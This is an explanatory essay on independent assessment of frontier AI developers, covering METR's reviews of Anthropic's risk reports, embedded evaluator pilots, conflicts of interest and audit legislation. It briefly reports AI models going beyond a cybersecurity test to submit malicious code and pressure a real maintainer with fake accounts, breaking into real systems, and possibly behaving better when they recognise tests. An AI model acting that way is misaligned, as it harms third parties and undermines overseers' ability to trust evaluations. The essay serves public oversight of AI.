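In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported the new estimate with eight claims, including that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly. Other claims concerned how well Anthropic had aligned the models and whether it would catch misbehavior in time.

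In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

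The reasons for concluding that a model is safe matter because they determine how long that conclusion will hold. A well-aligned model may stay safe as it becomes more capable, but one that is safe only because it is too weak to do much damage gets more dangerous with every improvement, and Anthropic improves its models quickly.

METR also read material that Anthropic left out of the public version. Some of the withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since examples of failed monitoring could help someone evade it. Still, anyone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way to tell.

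Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. An unused veto can still make reviewers more cautious, though these reviewers don't seem to have been very cautious when they wrote "far from adequate".

### Measuring how fast research was accelerating

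METR had much more access to the company in its next project. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and use of AI, but did not try out the unreleased models.

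Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence is an index that combines many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

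*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated that as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait days for a training run to finish, and METR had already shown that programmers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all.

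The assessment also showed that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in August. The public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two. It said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

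The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could also describe a speedup of 1.3, and many readers would have imagined a figure close to that. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The wording matters for policy because Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The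 timing alone doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

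Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence is serious: publishing how to speed up AI research could worsen the race that many people at the company fear. But a company protecting its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't separate the two motives. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and where the redactions mattered, helps a little. The public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR has less to gain from the conclusion.

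### What testers found

Government testers can find problems too. In 2025, according to OpenAI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who also tricked the AI itself could have used the flaws to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project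 and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

Within a month, Anthropic announced changes to its security and alignment work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed this incident and some earlier ones on poor operational security and on two flaws in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both flaws in its documents, but the institute showed what they could lead to outside a simulation.

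Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario. Statements that they were being tested also appeared more often in their output, so the improvement may be partly due to their recognizing the test. The institute also stopped turning on internet access by default in such tests.

An assessor's request for files can help a company find problems it missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude broke into real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four break-ins happened in tests that an outside partner had built and mistakenly connected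 to the internet, so bringing in outsiders also creates risks.

### Who controls what the assessors publish

Outside assessors used to get much less time and freedom. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is training it or using it internally. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, wants outsiders to work inside the company with an employee's access.

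Anthropic now gives six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

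Sam Altman had also promised "employee level" access at OpenAI. The pilot that followed in November looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own task and limits. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

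| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers (six staff, four months) | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are (six weeks) | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
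| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then perhaps its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The limit on Transluce amounts to a veto over the results that might matter most, since a developer's most capable models are often unreleased. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive an unredacted copy of the findings. The committee will therefore have a source of information that doesn't report to Altman.

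OpenAI also agreed to let assessors explain the limits on their work. Transluce can list the requests for access that OpenAI refused. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from asking Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, and that let Apollo report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights an essential part of the agreement. They make it harder for OpenAI to present a restricted study as a complete one, though they don't give the public the missing evidence.

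Mowshowitz liked the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot does not fulfill Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that an outside assessor's access to a company is not evidence in itself, and that the question is how to make the assessor's results useful. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

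METR's team had more access at Anthropic than it had expected, but it reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what it meant. More access might not have resolved the uncertainty.

Access is more likely to produce evidence when the assessor chooses what to look at. If a developer gives an assessor 1,000 transcripts in which its monitoring worked, the assessor could read every one and learn almost nothing about how often monitoring fails. A random sample of 1,000 would be much more informative, even if the developer removed all the names. It also helps if the assessor says in advance what result would count against the company, because otherwise both sides can find a reassuring interpretation afterwards.

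### The missing studies of people

None of the four assessments at OpenAI examines how ChatGPT affects the people who use it or lose work because of it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are about catastrophes because that is the subject of the reports. Brundage and colleagues include "emergent social phenomena" among the four kinds of risk that auditors should cover, but their examples are addiction to AI and help with self-harm. Job losses and damage to elections don't fit easily into an audit of safety and security.

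Testing a model is also quicker than studying its users. An assessor can give a model the same hacking task 43 times in a few days, but would have to follow people for months to learn whether a chatbot makes them lonelier. Usage records are the natural place to start studying users, but they contain many private conversations that users never agreed to share with outside assessors.

Some checks would be quite easy, though, including one on OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. An assessor inside the company could draw 100,000 of these users at random and have software count those who show such signs, without reading any conversations. If OpenAI is right, the count should be about 150, and between roughly 126 and 174 in 95% of samples. A true rate of 0.3% would produce about 300, so a single sample could expose an error that large.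 The assessor would still need to check the software on a few conversations, with the users' consent.

OpenAI could test whether ChatGPT worsens users' distress by releasing an update to a random half of willing users six months before the rest and letting an outside assessor choose what to measure. OpenAI's own trial of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users mainly measured whether people liked it, but an assessor might have asked users about their friendships.

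An assessor working inside a developer can learn less about how its products affect jobs. With the right access, METR's Tom Cunningham, a former OpenAI economist, might be able to count how many insurers have given claims processing to Claude. He would still need the insurers' payroll records to see how many claims handlers they dismissed.

### Are outsiders too slow?

A good deal of evidence supports the objection that outside assessors know less than a company's staff and find things out later. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, because METR did not have enough hard tasks. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's August report 97 and 113 days after the cutoff date for the models the report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, those 113 days brought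 as much progress as seven and a half months used to.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the outside assessors at METR had also not expected the acceleration to be substantial, although the companies had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their work. Some lapses are visible mainly from inside a company. The August report disclosed that for eleven months Anthropic had not run its filters against biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

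These are good reasons to keep the company's staff involved and to let assessors in earlier. They are weaker reasons to do without assessors, because the public sees only what the company publishes, not everything its staff know. In August, Anthropic's staff knew that the acceleration might already exceed a factor of two, but the public read "not yet". Although METR's estimate came almost three months later, it was the first clear statement of this that most people outside the company could read.

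An assessor doesn't have to know more than the staff to be useful. Checking an argument is usually easier than producing it, and a careful reader with the private version could have made several of METR's criticisms. Even with their extra knowledge, the staff didn't settle the hardest questions. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

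## How independent are the outside assessors?

Outside assessors have their own interests. METR takes no money from AI developers but needs their permission to see unreleased models, and Apollo Research charges developers for its work. Neither arrangement is improper or has to distort anything, but a reader deciding how far to trust an assessment should know who chose the assessor, who paid, who controlled access, who could edit the report, and where the assessor's staff used to work or hope to work next.

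### How a finding can bend without an instruction

A company can get a favorable assessment by choosing who does it, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five honest groups use different methods and would estimate a model's chance of causing some harm at 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. If the assessor were chosen at random, the expected estimate would be 10%. If the company instead uses the groups' earlier work to pick one of the two most reassuring, the expected estimate is 7%.

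Developers often choose the timing too. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), wrote that they may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible advice for a developer that wants to learn from the assessment, but it lets the developer judge which signals are meaningful.

Fees influence assessors more slowly. Suppose an assessor has a contract worth $2 million a year and thinks the company is 90% likely to renew it after a reassuring report, but only 60% likely after an alarming one. An alarming report then lowers the assessor's expected revenue for the next year by $600,000. This incentive exists even if nobody at the company mentions it and the assessor's managers never consciously consider it.

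An assessor that charges nothing can still lose its access. If a developer doesn't invite it back, the assessor can study only the models that anyone can buy. This gives it a reason to save its harshest criticism for cases where the evidence is overwhelming, and such cases are rare when a risk is new.

A company that can edit a report may leave an unwelcome conclusion in place but remove the evidence for it, so that the conclusion looks like opinion. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose those redactions, but writers who expect redactions may also leave material out in advance, and disclosing the redactions would not reveal these omissions.

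Assessors' careers can also bias them. Most people who know how companies train frontier models learned it at one of those companies, which generally pay much more than nonprofits do. An evaluator may hope to work at the company one day, or have friends there. Others may be biased against a company because they left it angry.

### The evaluators' own terms

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedding outside evaluators, a network of twelve assessment organizations published an open letter on how to do it. Transluce founded the network, the AI Evaluator Forum, and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

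1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. The companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company brings in several organizations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. Redaction is a time-limited process, and only for protecting such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
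4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a result.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

More than 100 people signed at first, and the number later passed 200. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Many other signatories run or work for organizations that assess AI, and would gain if companies had to let more assessors in. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, but these assessors are proposing the terms on which others should employ them.

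Current arrangements don't meet these terms. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, one of its evaluators, probably passes that test, because Anthropic is a small part of its business. But the two also have a commercial partnership, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to large companies. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" the Forum would rule out.

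The third condition might not have changed METR's November assessment much, because Anthropic could probably have defended most of its redactions as protecting intellectual property.

The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which it published in December 2025 and which companies and evaluators can adopt voluntarily. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff helped to write it, and it covers independence, access and transparency. The part on independence has three main requirements:

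- The company under assessment has no organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator publishes a policy on conflicts of interest and follows it.
- The evaluator discloses conflicts relevant to the particular assessment. A checklist asks, for instance, whether anyone working on it also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, who co-wrote the studies of industry influence on social media research, thinks these rules give the evaluators an appearance of independence they haven't earned. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced the money and careers behind the Forum's members. It found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that those charities set up or support evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of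 the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has spent heavily on reducing the risk of human extinction.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, which sets AI standards, and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley also worked for a charity and a research center with funding from the same movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the evaluators of BP and Shell had similar ties to those companies.

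His map of connections shows that the ties exist, but not that they changed a finding. METR has called one of Anthropic's risk reports "far from adequate", and a captured assessor would be unlikely to write that. The donors' influence may be easier to see in the choice of subject. People who give money because they fear extinction will mostly support assessors who study catastrophes, and an assessor who concluded that catastrophe was very unlikely would have trouble justifying a larger budget. Shared donors could thus make assessors too alarmed about some risks and inattentive to others, such as what happens to claims handlers, without making them lenient toward the companies. Some assessors do study other risks. Transluce, for example, has evaluated how models behave in conversations about mental health.

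People involved in the Forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1. After reading it, he listed its loopholes in a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). That article appeared on December 3, so the Forum has had little time to answer it.

The most serious gap is in the employment question, which covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the assessment. It misses an evaluator who left a developer last month, has just finished consulting for one, or is considering a job offer from one. Scientific journals usually ask about past ties as well, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

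Bak-Coleman learned from METR's own disclosures that one evaluator on its November assessment had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, so it disclosed more than that question required.

It is hard to say which finding such a person would have been tempted to favor. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors might have welcomed news that its models were improving twice as fast as before. But the same assessment was embarrassing for Anthropic because it showed that the company had understated the acceleration in August.

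Another example is Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025 and joined METR. He is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his previous job. Cunningham left in frustration at OpenAI's limits on publishing, so readers might worry more that he would be too hard on the company than too easy on it, but they would still want to know that he had worked there.

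AEF-1 also bars the company under assessment from controlling the assessor, but it doesn't expressly bar that company's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't disqualify Goodfire on that ground. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to a competing drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

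His other objections concern friends and relatives outside an evaluator's immediate household, donors who own undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and evaluators' wish to be invited back. The last is probably the hardest to fix with a checklist, because nearly every assessor would have to answer that they want to be invited back.

### What METR and Transluce do about it

METR's test for conflicts of interest is broader than AEF-1's employment question. Its staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed. In the version Bak-Coleman quotes, they then ask whether, if METR published all of this, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test covers job talks, old employers and siblings without listing them. Its weakness is that METR decides what the reasonable person would think.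 Publishing the details would let readers decide for themselves.

METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. METR acknowledges on its About METR page that it uses a significant amount of free model access from developers. The page also lists donors from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024, so METR's supporters may include people with the kind of indirect stake that worries Bak-Coleman.

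Transluce accepts money from AI developers' employees and reports how much. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic staff and 6% from OpenAI staff, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of this money was donated without conditions on its use. Transluce owns no shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it from evaluating that developer's systems.

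A third of Transluce's income came from people who have more to give when Anthropic does well. Other assessors could come to depend on such donors too, because the Anthropic founders' pledges to charity are worth nearly $120 billion at the November 20 share price. If 1% of that went to AI assessors, they would receive more than $1 billion. A ban on employees' donations may be hard to apply to a foundation that a founder endowed but no longer directs.

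Assessors could also ask for less trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing the evidence about risk instead of relying on opaque judgments. She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims that anyone can verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. An assessor interpreting an ambiguous test has much more room for wishful thinking than an accountant checking a bank balance, so conflicts of interest matter more in AI than they would in a more mature field.

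### Who should pay, and who should choose?

Apollo Research defends charging developers in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. It says it generally asks for the market rate. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and excludes staff who have a financial interest in them. These rules stop a company from buying a particular verdict, but the company can still hire a different evaluator the next year.

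Financial auditing has the same problem, since companies choose and pay their auditors. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such work and created a board to inspect audit firms, but no similar body inspects AI assessors yet.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to companies. This resembles the system that worked in Gujarat's pollution trial, although the trial also included surprise repeat readings. The fee would be optional, however, and developers with a lot to hide would have little reason to opt in.

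A government body could also be biased. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A government that badly wants its country's companies to win an AI race might not assign the most skeptical assessors.

An insurer has a better reason to assess risks accurately, because it loses money if it underestimates them. However, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers lack a trusted basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification would give them one. Insurance might then pay for more verification. Even then, an insurer would care only about harm that leads to a claim, and job losses rarely do.

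| Arrangement | Choice of assessor | Pay | Access | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | Not repaired | Partly, if the fee is fixed in advance | Not repaired | Depends on the contract |
| Levy fund pays, company chooses | Not repaired | Mostly repaired | Not repaired | Depends on the contract |
| State assigns, levy fund pays | Repaired, apart from political pressure | Repaired | Only if the law compels access | Only if the law limits redaction |
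| Insurer demands and pays | Repaired for insured harms | Repaired for insured harms | Partly, since the insurer can refuse cover | Insurer may see everything, but the public may not |

None of these arrangements, even the insurance route, deals with the movement of staff. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer.

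A waiting period would help. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A similar rule could keep AI evaluators from joining a developer for a year after assessing it. But some good people would then refuse to become evaluators, and a ban of several years might leave the assessors with hardly anyone who understands the models.

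### Rules that call for outside assessors

Governments have started to ask for outside assessment, but in all the main American and European measures the developer picks the assessor.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who selects the assessor? | Are social effects in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31 | The company | No deadline covers them |
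| FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committees | The company, with federal licenses for some assessors | No, only catastrophic risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force, but requires no audit | The company, if it uses one | No, only catastrophic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | The company, by criteria the EU is developing | Partly |

Anthropic says that companies pledged under the White House accord of September 2026 to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3 the White House gave six of the companies until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, so the companies will choose their auditors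 before those standards exist.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would go further by creating two kinds of assessor. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, licensed "independent verification organizations" would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. Large developers would also have to bring in an auditor to certify that they follow their own frameworks. These are separate assessments because a company could fully comply with a weak framework.

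A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to PolicyRisk. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. In a summary of the bill quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, developers "must retain a licensed IVO" (independent verification organization), which suggests that they would choose their own verifiers too.

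Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach. Fathom likes that verifiers would compete and that the government could revoke a verifier's license when its work fails in practice. Competition could improve testing methods, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose the verifier that approves them most easily.

Revoking licenses is a weak remedy for rare disasters, because a careless verifier can look good for a long time. If it overlooks a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance that nothing happens in ten years. The IAPP reported that an early draft also protected verifiers from liability, which would remove another reason for care. Inspecting a sample of each verifier's work would catch more of these mistakes.

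According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would let states keep their powers to protect consumers and minors. That could affect Illinois, whose legislature has passed SB 315, which requires independent audits. States would have more room to investigate what chatbots do to children than to audit models for catastrophic risk.

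California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. A developer could comply by disclosing that it used none. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the state now wants mandatory audits, but its lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

The European Union's code of practice is the most demanding of the measures already in use. It requires developers of the most capable models to have independent outsiders evaluate those models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The EU's AI Office is also working on a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence,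 according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If the office publishes the scores, a company could still hire a weak assessor, but everyone would see that it had. Experts from 19 organizations commented on the proposal in July. The office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some may have been helping to design a system that would score them.

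The code also comes closest to covering social effects. Developers must always assess four risks, which are weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also consider other risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. A developer can therefore decide for itself whether job losses are a systemic risk that someone should assess.

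The Center for Democracy and Technology, which belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, warned about this kind of narrowness in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Miranda Bogen and colleagues write that a badly designed assessment system could miss the main ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company that has passed an audit of biological weapons risk can describe its model as independently assessed, and many customers will assume that the assessor looked at everything.

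A 2021 New York City law requires employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. It seems to have been too narrow to change much. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

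## Who besides the companies could forecast and plan?

Unlike an auditor, which can do its whole job inside one company, a body that plans for AI's effects on claims handlers needs data from many firms, because insurers buy models from several developers. It also needs economists who can estimate where dismissed handlers would find work and how that would affect wages there. It needs a public mandate, where an auditor needs only a contract, and someone with the power to tax or legislate has to use its findings. Several public bodies meet some of these conditions, but none meets all of them.

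### Congress's former technology office

The closest American precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. It produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its budget peaked at about $21 million in 1995. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) put its staff at 190 that year.

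Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment. They could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which gave them more power to obtain data than any assessor now working at OpenAI or Anthropic has. The staff brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed, then set out options without recommending one, leaving the choice to elected members.

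OTA took most of a decade to earn both parties' trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, a columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office, and board members had their own aides working there. The board then stepped back from hiring and from choosing advisory panels. In 1984 OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defense. The conservative Heritage Foundation called the paper politically biased. Three reviewers defended it, but OTA's director had chosen them, and Heritage thought they were unsympathetic to missile defense.

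Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting budgets. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, praised its work but said other agencies did the same thing. Critics also found it slow, since a report could take 18 months or more. Erica Goldman, who wrote the Federation's article, thinks the underlying problem was that too few members used it. Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study, so most members of Congress would have lost little when it closed.

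The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, took over some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. On October 29, 2026, five representatives introduced a bill to create a successor to OTA. One of them, Jay Obernolte, also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act on outside assessment. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*).

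Two weeks is long enough to summarize what economists know about AI and insurance jobs, but not to do new research. Borrowed staff would bring badly needed expertise, though some might be judging a company they expected to return to. The bill also doesn't specify any funding, and similar bills have failed. Supporters most recently asked for $6 million, about 47 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

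### International scientific panels

Two international panels summarize research on AI for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate leaders.

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts wrote the report, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations, according to the report's Office of the Chair. The report focuses on risks and how to reduce them, and makes no specific policy recommendations.

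The United Nations' panel has a broader remit, which includes the economy, health, human rights and democracy. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy.

This panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on July 1. In September it published a brief on that summer's breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). So not every public body takes 18 months, as OTA did, although this panel summarizes research, which takes less time than doing it.

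The panel's mandate is to analyze existing research, so it can't order a developer or an insurer to hand over records. If OpenAI's economists publish only their most favorable studies, the panel will be summarizing a biased selection. It also isn't allowed to tell governments what to do. That probably helps it keep the confidence of countries that disagree about AI, but it weakens the link between evidence and decisions. The panel reports to an annual meeting of governments, next due in New York in May 2027. None of them has to act, and Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, has asked whether they will (UN News, 2026).

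Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. But most countries depend on AI systems they can't inspect or audit, according to the panel's report. For a government with few AI experts and no domestic AI company, a free summary by 40 scientists may still be much better than the alternative, which is often a developer's sales presentation.

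### Statistical agencies and central banks

Government statisticians hold much of the data that developers lack. American employers report wages to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter, and these records cover more than 95% of jobs. But most states don't ask for each worker's occupation, so the records can show that an insurer cut 200 people but not whether they were claims handlers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment by occupation, but it combines three years of surveys, which makes sudden changes hard to see.

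Governments could fix this by requiring employers to report their workers' occupations. Reporting would take employers some time, but it would probably improve job forecasts more than another round of model tests would.

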